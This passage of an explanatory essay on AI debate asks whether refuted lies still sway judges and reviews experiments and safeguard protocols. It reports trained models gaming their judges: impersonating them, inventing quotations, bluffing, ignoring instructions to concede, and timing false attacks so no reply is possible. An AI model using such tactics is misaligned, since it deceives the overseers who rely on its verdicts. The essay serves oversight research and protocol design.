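For example, the dishonest debater might win 30% of debates without the claim, 60% when the claim goes unanswered and 36% when it is refuted. The claim would then add 30 percentage points to the win rate when unanswered and 6 when refuted, so 20% of its effect would remain after refutation.

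Detecting a difference as small as 6 points takes many more people than these studies have used. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the plain and refuted versions would each need about 960 judges. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid each participant, paying both groups would cost about $8,600. AI judges would be cheaper, and the same model could read all three versions without remembering the others. But having one model judge the same debate a thousand times would reveal little about other debates, so the researchers would need many different debates.

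The hardest part is making sure the judges accept the refutation. Researchers could ask them after the verdict whether the claim was true, but they shouldn't just drop everyone who says yes. People who accept a sound refutation are probably more careful readers who would have done better in any version. A safer method would be to test the refutations on a separate group first and use only those that nearly everyone accepts. Asking judges how likely the claim is to be true would also help separate reasonable remaining doubt from bias.

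A fourth version would show whether a debater gains by lying. It would replace the lie with the debater's best truthful argument, which is a stronger alternative than neutral text. If the truthful argument wins 40% of debates and the refuted lie wins 36%, the debater has no reason to lie, even though the lie still has some influence on the judge.

The result of an experiment could easily depend on which false claims it uses. An ugly accusation or an absurd number may still sway the judge strongly after it is refuted, while a dull factual error may have no effect, so researchers could conclude little about other kinds of claim from testing only one. They could have a model write hundreds of false claims and look for those that sway judges most after being refuted. They would then have to test those claims on new judges, because the top scorer among several hundred will seem more persuasive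 than it is through luck alone.

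## Whether training would teach debaters to use the tactic

Researchers could search through hundreds of false claims for those that sway judges even after refutation. Debate training would run much the same search, even if nobody intended it to. A claim that won once by luck usually fails on later tries, so training tends to keep what works reliably. Trained debaters have learned to exploit judges, but nobody has yet shown one gaining from a claim that its opponent had refuted.

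### A theory in which lies never pay

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), an early mathematical treatment of AI debate, describes the world as a long list of features. Two debaters take turns revealing features to a judge who reasons perfectly but will hear only a fixed number of them. The debaters choose which features to reveal but cannot lie about them. Kovařík and Carey defend this restriction by arguing that lying is a bad move if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it.

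That argument depends entirely on the penalty. If the claim cannot be retracted, lying is a bad move only when the penalty outweighs the claim's remaining influence on the judge, and nothing in the model guarantees that it does.

Even truthful debaters can mislead this judge. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater has turns, either side can present all of them and the judge reaches the right answer. With one more feature, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its joints are sound, and each debater has ten turns. The debater who correctly says that the bridge is safe runs out of turns before covering the last joint, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning sound joints.

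A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. In the holiday debate, this would be like Alice revealing that an ordinary passport will arrive too late, when an expedited one would arrive in time. The judge's belief in Bali falls sharply until Bob uses a turn to point out the expedited passport. It then returns to exactly where it was, so Alice has gained only the turn that Bob lost. (In a worse version, one objection takes several turns to answer.) The experiments on corrected news reports suggest that a human judge's belief may not fully recover, so the same move could also leave some doubt about Bali.

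Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to later work. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sketches an analysis in which debaters steer the argument towards the judge's systematic errors. Being swayed by refuted claims would be one such error, but the analysis doesn't establish that judges make it.

### If both debaters lie

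When two debaters each add a lie that sways the judge equally, the effects that remain after refutation cancel out, as in the earlier numerical model. But that model put no limit on how much the debaters could say. If turns are limited, each lie takes the place of a true argument, and the two sides give up different arguments.

Kovařík and Carey analyse a case where this is easy to calculate. The arguments are independent pieces of evidence, so their weights add up on the log-odds scale, and each debater does best by using its strongest arguments first. Suppose each debater has three turns. The honest debater's best true arguments favour the right answer by 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 2 to 1. The dishonest debater's best true arguments favour the wrong answer by 3 to 1, 1.2 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. Either debater can replace any of these with a false claim that counts 6 to 1 in its favour until the opponent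 refutes it. For simplicity, assume that refuting a claim takes no turn and lying carries no penalty.

| Weight of a lie after refutation | Honest debater uses | Dishonest debater uses | Judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Three true arguments | Three true arguments | 75% |
| 1.7 to 1 (30% remains) | Three true arguments | One true argument, two lies | 58% |
| 2.4 to 1 (50% remains) | One true argument, two lies | One true argument, two lies | 50% |

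In the middle row, only the dishonest debater has arguments weak enough to be worth replacing with lies. In the last row, both debaters lie and their lies cancel exactly. The judge has to guess, because the lies have replaced the true arguments that favoured the right answer.

The side with fewer good true arguments therefore gains more from the tactic. That will usually be the side defending the wrong answer, but when the truth is complicated, as with the bridge, it may be the side defending the right one. Lies from that side could then make the verdicts more accurate while teaching the model to lie.

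Penalties can widen the gap, because a debater who expects to win has more to lose by getting caught. In the earlier model, if half of a lie's weight remains after refutation, a forfeiture rule deters the honest debater once the judge enforces it in about 20% of debates, but deterring the dishonest debater takes about 39%. Enforcing the rule in 30% of debates would therefore stop only the honest debater from lying.

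### How a tactic spreads without intent

A common way to train a model with reinforcement learning is to have it write several answers to the same question, score each one, and make the above-average answers more likely. The calculation uses only the text and score of each answer, not the model's reasons for writing it.

Suppose a debater wins 30% of the debates in which it makes no false claim and 36% of those in which it makes one that the opponent refutes. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of debate more common in proportion to how often it wins. The odds of seeing the false claim then grow by a fifth every round. If it starts in one debate in a thousand, it appears in half of them after 38 rounds. Real training is noisier, but the false claim will still spread if the debater occasionally makes it early on and it keeps a steady advantage. If the debater could instead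 win 40% of debates with its best truthful argument, the same process would make the false claim rarer each round.

Very simple models can learn to fool a judge this way. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics without an opponent. Most of the judges were larger models. The smaller trained model had half a billion parameters and could solve only a third of the problems. Over 150 to 250 training steps of 64 answers each, the judges accepted more and more answers. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on new problems rose by at most four percentage points for any pairing of model and judge, although single runs gained up to 8.5. Accuracy fell sharply under the weaker judges.

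Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The model produced many wrong answers, and training favoured the ones that looked right. A model this small is unlikely to have been trying to deceive its judge.

Text can mislead a judge even when it isn't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers. Adding a plain explanation of the answer lowered their rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. Two of the strongest judges instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The experiment shows how easily misleading text arises, but it doesn't show how much that text would still mislead judges after an opponent replied, because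 none of them saw a reply.

### Whether a better judge slows this down

How quickly and deeply training corrupts a judge's verdicts might depend on how far the judge is ahead of the model it judges, or on how good the judge is. The two usually go together, so Wang compared pairs in which they did not go together to find out which mattered.

In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters oversaw the half-billion-parameter model, and a judge with 7 billion oversaw a model with 1.5 billion. If the gap between judge and model were what mattered, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long, because it was further ahead of its model. But its rate of rejecting wrong answers halved after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. A second comparison had a similar result. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from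 wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69).

Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and Wang doesn't claim otherwise. Still, if residual influence is a weakness of the judge, these results suggest that keeping the debaters weak would give little protection, and that a better judge would not give complete protection either. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about a fifth of wrong answers at the start and about half by the end.

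Stronger judges have also failed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before they decide learned to produce adversarial outputs that fooled even strong judges such as GPT-4.1. People may be no harder to fool, since 62% of Liu and colleagues' participants who explained their verdict on a manipulated debate had sided with the manipulative debater.

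### What debaters learned when they had an opponent

The training runs by Kenton and colleagues show the effect of having an opponent argue back. A solver, from the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and was not updated during training. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

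In the simplest version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted, and in a third, the solver could also reply to the critic. One model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. With no critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the solver's reward rose. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Besides impersonating the judge, the solver learned to sound authoritative, take shortcuts and declare problems flawed.

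With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. After the peak, accuracy held steady with a critic but declined without one. This matters more than the small gain at the peak because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when a model has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

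The critic's behavior was less reassuring, because the reward overrode its instructions. In the default version, it was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Solvers told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore their instructions and solve the problems correctly. Telling debaters not to lie is therefore unlikely to help much if lying wins debates.

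Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed, routinely inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with a critic and no reply. The extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

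Refutation helped most where the judge was weakest. But the critic behaved much the same whether or not the solver could answer, which suggests that it kept bluffing even after its bluffs became easy to expose. An invented quotation is about as easy to refute as a claim can be, because the judge can check it against the solution. This bluffing is the closest any of these experiments comes to the tactic.

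However, critics may bluff simply because they have little to lose, whether or not refuted bluffs have any lasting influence on the judge. A critic facing a correct solution has no decisive objection to make and gets almost no reward for conceding. The rules penalised excess length and bad formatting but not false claims. If a bluff fools the judge one time in twenty, it is therefore worth making even when refutation completely cancels it the other nineteen times.

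### An attack timed to avoid a reply

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less capable models and easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues summarise the result by saying that accuracy rose while exploitation of the judge worsened. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The solver still kept improving, apparently because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted.

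When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solver could no longer respond. Kovařík and Carey had predicted something like this, noting that debaters can get away with much bolder claims when they know the opponent can't react. They suggested testing whether changing who speaks last makes a big difference to who wins. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

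This exploit is nearly the reverse of the tactic, because the critic gained by placing its false claim where nobody could refute it. That fits the ordinary view that refutation makes a lie less persuasive, but it doesn't show that a refuted lie has no effect. A debater whose opponent can always reply might still resort to a lie that keeps some of its effect after being refuted.

Kenton and colleagues also found a reason to expect training to favour some lies over others. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was much smaller for a model trained on the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Training has little chance to reinforce a false claim about one theorem, because the claim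 is useful in only a few debates. It has more chances to reinforce an accusation that the opponent misquoted something, which fits almost any debate. If debaters do learn to make unretractable claims, they will probably be general ones like this.

### Signs that refuted claims may not pay

In some experiments, debaters have learned more encouraging habits. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had a model debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training it to win made the judge's verdicts four percentage points more accurate, and the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as before. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed didn't improve accuracy in this way, and the consultant quoted less after training.

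Arnesen and colleagues argue that if a tactic works equally well for true and false answers, learning it shouldn't make the judge more accurate. The improvement in the judge's accuracy is therefore evidence that the debaters learned something useful. It doesn't rule out that they also learned such tactics, which may leave accuracy unchanged when both sides use them equally.

Their debates are also a poor test of refuted claims, because refutation hardly affected the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time when debaters could respond to each other and 75% of the time when each side wrote its speeches without seeing the other's. Verdicts were equally accurate in one-round debates, where debaters had no chance to respond. The tactic requires a refutation that the judge accepts, but in these debates either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge took little notice of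 the refutations.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way with no critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective of ten critiques made no significant difference beyond that, so a mild search for more persuasive critiques didn't find a powerful tactic. However, a search among ten critiques will usually miss a tactic that the model tries once in a thousand attempts, whereas training can gradually make a rare tactic more common.

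One observation from the same experiments counts directly against the tactic. The critics had no private space to think, so they would often allege a flaw, realise that it wasn't one, and go through several more before finding a real mistake. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge was very suspicious of them. The withdrawn claims hurt critics even when they turned out to be right. Arcadia Alignment mentions this only in passing and gives no numbers, but if judges generally react this way, training will teach debaters to avoid claims they expect to lose.

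### What it would take to show planning

None of these experiments reports a debater making a claim that it expected to be refuted because it thought the claim would help anyway. Researchers would have some chance of noticing this. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment reasoned privately before they spoke, and a solver told to answer wrongly sometimes mentioned its instructions. But a debater can learn the tactic without putting it into words, so finding no mention of it in the debater's reasoning would be only weak evidence that the debater wasn't using it.

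The tactic is also unlikely to appear in mathematics, because the judge can often redo the calculation. Nobody has published a comparable training run on questions the judge can't check, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

A more telling experiment would track how often debaters make refuted claims over the course of training. Researchers could ensure that every false claim receives a sound refutation, perhaps from a stronger model, and reward critics for admitting that a solution is correct, so that critics who bluff give up that reward. If refuted claims only waste the debater's turn, they should become rarer during training. If they become more common while the judge still agrees that they are false, training has taught debaters the tactic, whether or not they understand why it works.

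## Debate rules that could remove the advantage

Designers of AI debate could change the rules before anyone finds out whether training teaches this tactic. To compare the options, we can use the earlier numerical model, in which a judge starts at even odds, honest evidence favours the truth 2 to 1, and a lie favours the wrong answer 6 to 1. If the lie keeps half its weight after refutation, it raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. A rule can keep the lie from reaching the judge, remove its remaining influence after refutation, or penalise the debater who told it. A rule can also give the judge a narrower question, on which honest evidence is stronger.

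### Screening claims before the judge reads them

One proposal borrowed from evidence law puts a mediator between the debaters and the judge. The mediator removes forbidden kinds of argument, such as unsupported accusations, before the judge sees them. Courts use pretrial rulings for the same purpose, but a lawyer can defy a ruling by blurting something out. Debaters can't do this in a written debate, because everything they write goes through the mediator first.

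In the model, screening changes how often the lie reaches the judge. If the mediator catches 80% of lies, the liar's average chance of winning falls from 55% to about 38%, which is still higher than the 33% it could expect without lying. Lying raises the debater's chance at any catch rate below 100%, so a debater that loses nothing when a claim is removed should keep trying, and training will favour the lies that get through. A simple remedy is to stop the debater from reusing the space a removed claim took up. If its best truthful argument would have raised its chance to 40%, lying is then the worse choice, at about 38%.

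Someone also has to check the mediator, who reads the same lies as the judge and can fall for them. This matters less if the rules concern the form of an argument, because a mediator can see that an accusation cites no evidence without knowing whether it is true. But a mediator who has to decide whether a technical claim is true is doing the judge's job and probably has the same weaknesses.

People may not be good at this work. Few of Liu and colleagues' participants could name the manipulated side, although nobody had told them in advance to look for manipulation. Designers could test an AI mediator by planting forbidden claims in old debates and counting how many it misses. They should also count the sound arguments it removes, because removing the honest evidence in the model would leave the judge at 50%. They would have to keep updating the test as debaters learn what the mediator misses.

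*Can we trust the judge* proposes a milder version, in which a third AI agent flags subclaims that seem likely to exploit human cognitive weaknesses. Human judges rate how true each subclaim is before they choose a winner. Flagging doesn't remove sound arguments, but the judge still reads the flagged claim, so a flag works much like a curative instruction. Flags may work better when placed before the claim, as information about sources did in the waterworks experiment.

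Designers could also penalise debaters during training whenever a detector finds a forbidden argument. But the debaters may learn to evade the detector instead, for example by turning a bare accusation into an insinuating question. Limits that a program can check, such as the 150-word cap Kenton and colleagues put on critiques, are harder to evade. A cap also restricts honest debaters, though, and Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to allow richer exchanges without giving debaters new ways to exploit the judge.

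### Deleting refuted claims and bringing in a fresh judge

Designers could let the debaters argue freely instead of screening claims in advance, then have a referee delete each refuted claim and its refutation from the transcript. A judge who had seen none of the deleted material would read the rest and pick the winner. A mistrial also allows a new jury that hasn't heard the improper remark to decide the case, but it requires a whole new trial, whereas the debate would not have to be repeated.

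Once the referee deletes a claim, it carries no weight in the judge's decision. The fresh judge also has no impressions to reconsider from when the lie still seemed true.

The referee has to decide which claims the debaters have refuted. That is easier than it sounds for this tactic, because the tactic only works as described when the judge accepts the refutation, and a referee as good as the judge would accept it too. The lie may still influence the referee, but that does little harm because the referee doesn't choose the winner.

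A referee is less useful when it doesn't understand the refutation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which the strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. If that model had been the referee, it might have kept the false claims and deleted the objections to them.

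The more influence refuted lies have, the less it matters if a referee sometimes deletes honest evidence by mistake. Suppose the referee always deletes the lie but sometimes deletes the honest evidence too, which leaves the judge at 50%. If the lie would otherwise have kept a tenth of its weight, a judge who read everything would give the truth a probability of 63%, so deletion helps only if the referee removes the honest evidence in fewer than about a quarter of debates. If the lie would have kept half its weight, that probability would be 45%, so deletion helps even if the referee removes the honest evidence every time.

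Deleting a lie also doesn't give the honest debater back the turn it used for the refutation. In the earlier example with three turns each, the judge gave the truth a probability of 75% when both debaters used only true arguments. Suppose the dishonest debater replaces its weakest argument, worth 1.1 to 1, with a lie, and the honest debater gives up an argument worth 2 to 1 to refute it. After the referee deletes both the lie and the refutation, the judge's belief in the truth is only about 62%, so the dishonest debater has still gained about 13 percentage points. Designers can prevent this by giving refutations space separate from the debaters' main arguments.

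The edited transcript may also reveal what is missing, as the word "deleted" did in *Gray v. Maryland*. Later arguments that depend on the lie have to be removed too. Even then, the transcript could be accurate but misleading, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns.

Finally, the fresh judge never learns that one of the debaters lied, even though the lie may be useful evidence about who is right. Designers can still penalise the liar without involving the judge.

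### Making a caught liar lose

A forfeiture rule is the harshest way to remove the advantage of lying. A refuted lie still sways the judge as much as it would without the rule, but in the model, lying becomes unprofitable once the judge enforces the rule in about 39% of debates.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and his co-authors deliberately left this rule out. Their debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Even good debaters sometimes misread a story, and judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied. The researchers also wanted to see what norms the judges would develop on their own. They therefore asked judges only to report how likely each answer was to be correct.

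The judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This is some evidence that the tactic would fail with human judges, at least when the lie is blatant. But some dishonest debaters persuaded the judge that the honest debater had lied. Some honest debaters also made mistakes, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates, the honest debater had said something false that the opponent exposed. A strict forfeiture rule would have required the wrong verdict in those cases. The researchers expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

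A deeper objection is that catching one side in a lie doesn't show that the other side is right. When Bob refutes Alice's claim about the passport, he hasn't shown that Bali is a better destination than Alaska. A caught lie is evidence against a debater's answer only if opponents catch debaters defending wrong answers more often than those defending right ones. If the rates are 60% and 20% of debates, a catch counts 3 to 1 against the debater's answer.

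Early in training, when both debaters are still unskilled, they may well be caught making false claims at similar rates. Suppose each debater has a 40% chance of making a false claim that its opponent exposes, independently of the other. In 48% of debates exactly one of them does so, and a forfeiture rule effectively picks the winner at random. A judge who would have been right 67% of the time is then right 59% of the time. If the rule eventually teaches both debaters to stop lying, it no longer reduces accuracy, but training has to get through the early stage first.

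Designers could reduce this drawback by having the judge decide which answer the evidence supports and separately taking reward away from a debater who lied. This works best when experimenters assign the answers. If debaters choose their own, penalizing a debater for a careless claim in support of the correct answer also makes it slightly less likely to choose that answer.

Forfeiture can also reward vagueness. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a list of numbers too long for the judge to add up. One says the total is 92 and refuses to elaborate. The other says it is 91 and gives a subtotal for each half of the list. The second debater is much more helpful, but the subtotals give the opponent more chances to find a mistake. Under a rule that punishes only exposed falsehoods, refusing to elaborate is safer. The judge therefore also has to penalise debaters who won't support their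 claims, and those who falsely accuse an opponent of lying.

### Letting a debater stop the judge from reading

If a debater sees that its opponent's messages are affecting the judge in a way that no reply can undo, being able to tell the judge to stop reading them would help. But if that request always succeeded, every debater about to lose would make it. Lawyers have a similar motive to ask for a mistrial when a trial is going badly.

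One suggested solution is that when a debater objects, the judge stops reading the opponent's messages and a random draw gives the objector a 25% chance of winning. A debater who expects to win 33% of the time by arguing normally then has no reason to make a false objection.

The rule rewards real attacks. Suppose the same debater can send a message that would make the judge rule in its favour regardless of the arguments. The opponent can either let the message work and lose, or object and have a 25% chance of winning. The attacker therefore wins at least 75% of the time, compared with 33% for arguing normally. If both debaters can send such messages, each has an incentive to send one before the other does.

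Choosing a number other than 25% doesn't solve the problem. To stop this debater from attacking, the objector's chance of winning would have to be at least 67%, leaving the attacker with no more than 33%. But then the debater could make a false objection and win at least 67% of the time. To prevent false objections, the objector's chance would have to be no more than 33%. No number satisfies both conditions, and the same is true for any debater who expects to win less than half the time.

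A fixed chance doesn't depend on whether the objection is justified. The rules could instead require the objector to explain what is wrong with the opponent's message, and penalize whichever debater turns out to be at fault. That wouldn't help if the message had already taken control of the judge. A judge swayed by an unretractable claim can still follow the explanation, but has already read the claim. It would be safer to have a referee hear the objection and a fresh judge decide the debate.

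### Recursive debate and cross-examination

A more ambitious approach is to change what the judge decides. Barnes and colleagues developed a form of recursive debate after finding that dishonest debaters in free-text debates kept evading questions. Each round has four steps:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
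3. Each debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of its own argument, or challenges it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.

The rounds continue until the debaters reach a set limit or neither challenges an objection. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The two sides trace the function to a step that relies on a software library, then disagree about whether the library's documentation matches the version in use. The judge only has to check the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

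Evidence on such a narrow question should be much stronger than evidence on the original one. If it favours the truth 20 to 1, the dishonest debater has about a 5% chance of winning. A refuted lie from an earlier round that still counts 2.4 to 1 in the debater's favour raises this to 11%, a gain of 6 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original model. The dishonest debater also can't win by accumulating the remaining influence of several refuted lies, because losing the one disputed subclaim ends the debate. Courts sometimes do something similar by having jurors answer specific factual questions and leaving the trial judge to work out who wins.

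However, refuted claims can still reach the judge under these rules, because the transcript includes all the earlier rounds in case the judge needs them to understand the last one. Barnes and colleagues say the judge should focus mostly on the final round, which is close to telling a juror to disregard what came before. A fresh judge who read only a self-contained version of the final question would be better protected from refuted claims.

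A debater could also exploit concessions by making a shocking accusation, conceding as soon as the opponent objects, and leaving the accusation in the transcript for the judge to read. Penalizing concessions heavily would discourage honest debaters from admitting mistakes, so it seems better to delete the conceded claims.

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer. In the iceberg puzzle, the honest debater could ask an early copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it. The copy answers without access to the later arguments, so it can't choose the meaning that will turn out to be convenient. If the opponent later switches meanings, the honest debater can show the judge the earlier answer. This method suits AI systems because designers can restart a model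 from any earlier point, whereas a court can only keep witnesses from hearing each other's testimony.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seems to help in practice, and they prove that in theory it lets debate settle a wider range of problems. Buhl and colleagues value it because it penalizes debaters who make inconsistent claims at the same level of the debate.

In the model, cross-examination makes a successful refutation more likely but doesn't change how much of the lie's weight remains afterwards. It still helps, because a liar wins 75% of the time if nobody refutes the lie and 55% if the lie is refuted but keeps half its weight. But it turns some hard-to-refute claims into refuted claims that may still influence the judge.

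Debaters can also abuse cross-examination. The rules let them ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater words its answer badly one time in twenty, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer. Showing the judge a randomly chosen answer would avoid this. In a version for teams of two people, a challenger's partner tries to guess which of two definitions came from the opponent's partner, and a correct guess wins. If the definitions agree, the guess is a coin toss, so a team that expects to lose has a better chance of winning by making the challenge than by arguing. The right to stop the judge from reading creates the same problem.

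### Protocols with mathematical guarantees

Simple recursive debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments because the honest debater may not know which subclaim to attack. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors introduced in 2025, changes who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator can give the argument's subclaims low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

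The protocol works for true claims only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. If no such argument exists, an honest prover may lose. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, so instability makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

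*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this protocol and gives an example of stability. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published studies on a topic are correct and support it, and a debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so at least a quarter of the studies the debater relies on must fail. An opponent who checks one of those studies at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one. But if the debater relies on 50 studies out of 99, one bad study would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this delicate.

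The debaters then repeat the process on the subclaim the opponent picked. With a 25% chance at each of three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. The opponent would need nearly 150 runs to have a 90% chance of reaching one, far fewer than it would take to examine every subclaim if each level had 99. The new protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

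Both protocols leave little room for refuted lies to influence the judge, because the opponent contributes a probability or a choice of subclaim rather than a speech, and the judge sees only one narrow question. But the proofs represent human judgement as an oracle that answers each question, and they define the truth by its answers. They therefore assume that what the debaters said earlier doesn't affect the judge. If the designers add a written exchange to help a real judge with the final question, a false accusation in it could still sway the verdict even after being refuted.

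Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges can still let dishonest debaters win recursive debates. Suppose judges are wrong about 2% of narrow questions, always the same ones. A debate that ended on a random question would go wrong 2% of the time. But if a claim has 50 subclaims, and the errors are spread independently among them, there is a 64% chance that judges are wrong about at least one. A dishonest debater who can find that subclaim and steer the debate towards it wins, because the judge's error there settles a recursive debate. In an ordinary debate, the same error might be one consideration among many.

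It therefore matters who chooses which objection to pursue. Barnes and colleagues let the malicious debater choose, as a deliberately hard test of their rules. Random selection would protect an honest debater better, but the protocols that use it can't force a dishonest opponent to choose at random.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving asks for procedures that stay safe when people are systematically wrong about some questions. Asking more people or asking repeatedly can remove random errors, but not errors that everyone shares. The commenter Wei Dai asked how to decide what error rate such a procedure should tolerate, which is hard to answer for research questions whose correct answers nobody knows. Buhl and colleagues also list protocols that minimise the impact of systematic human error as an open problem.

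### Combining the safeguards

The safeguards act on different quantities, so designers could use several at once.

| Safeguard | What it changes in the model | Closest legal practice | Main weakness | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | How often the lie reaches the judge | Rulings before trial | Lies that get past the mediator still pay | Related limits only, such as word caps |
| Clean record and fresh judge | Share of the lie's weight that remains | Mistrial, edited confession | The referee may delete true claims | None published, apparently |
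| Forfeiture | Cost of exposure | Barring a retrial after deliberate misconduct | Punishes honest mistakes and rewards vagueness | Not as a strict rule, but human judges often punished obvious lies unprompted |
| Right to stop the reading | Replaces the verdict with a fixed chance | Request for a mistrial | Rewards either attacks or false objections | None published, apparently |
| Cross-examination | Chance of a successful refutation | Cross-examination of witnesses | Does not remove what remains of the lie | Informal trials by Barnes and colleagues |
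| Recursive debate | Strength of the honest evidence | Specific questions for jurors | One systematic error can decide the debate | Informal trials by Barnes and colleagues |
| Prover-estimator debate and its successor | What the judge has to decide | None close | Assumes reliable answers to narrow questions | Mathematical proofs |

Few experiments have tested the more elaborate protocols. According to Buhl and colleagues, most earlier experiments used simple protocols with little recursion. Barnes and colleagues mainly tested their rules on themselves and a few contractors, and revised the rules whenever they failed. This is a good way to find flaws, but it gives little evidence of how often a refuted lie would still win.

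The clean record addresses the tactic most directly, and it combines well with a mild penalty. If a referee deletes 80% of refuted lies and the rest reach the judge and keep half their weight, a liar wins about 38% of the time, so lying is still slightly profitable. The liar's chance falls back to 33% if it must also forfeit one in six of the debates in which the referee deletes a lie. It then forfeits about 13% of debates with a refuted lie, whereas without the clean record it would have to forfeit 39% for the same result. The lighter penalty also does less harm to honest debaters who make mistakes. If the referee deletes a false claim by the honest debater in 10% of debates, that debater would forfeit 10% of its debates under strict forfeiture but fewer than 2% under the one-in-six rule.

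## Choosing, instructing and training judges

The safeguards above work around the judge's weaknesses. Designers could instead keep a simple debate format and look for judges who are less swayed by refuted claims, or train judges to resist such claims.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who adjusts when somebody points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts, while a judge who accepts misleading evidence and ignores objections to it would teach debaters to supply more of it. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this an intuition and did not know whether most people are above the threshold. A judge who is still swayed by refuted claims falls between the judge who adjusts and the one who ignores objections, because they adjust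 only partly.

Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might be able to find, train or assemble "superjudges", based on results from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and they stayed better for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later.

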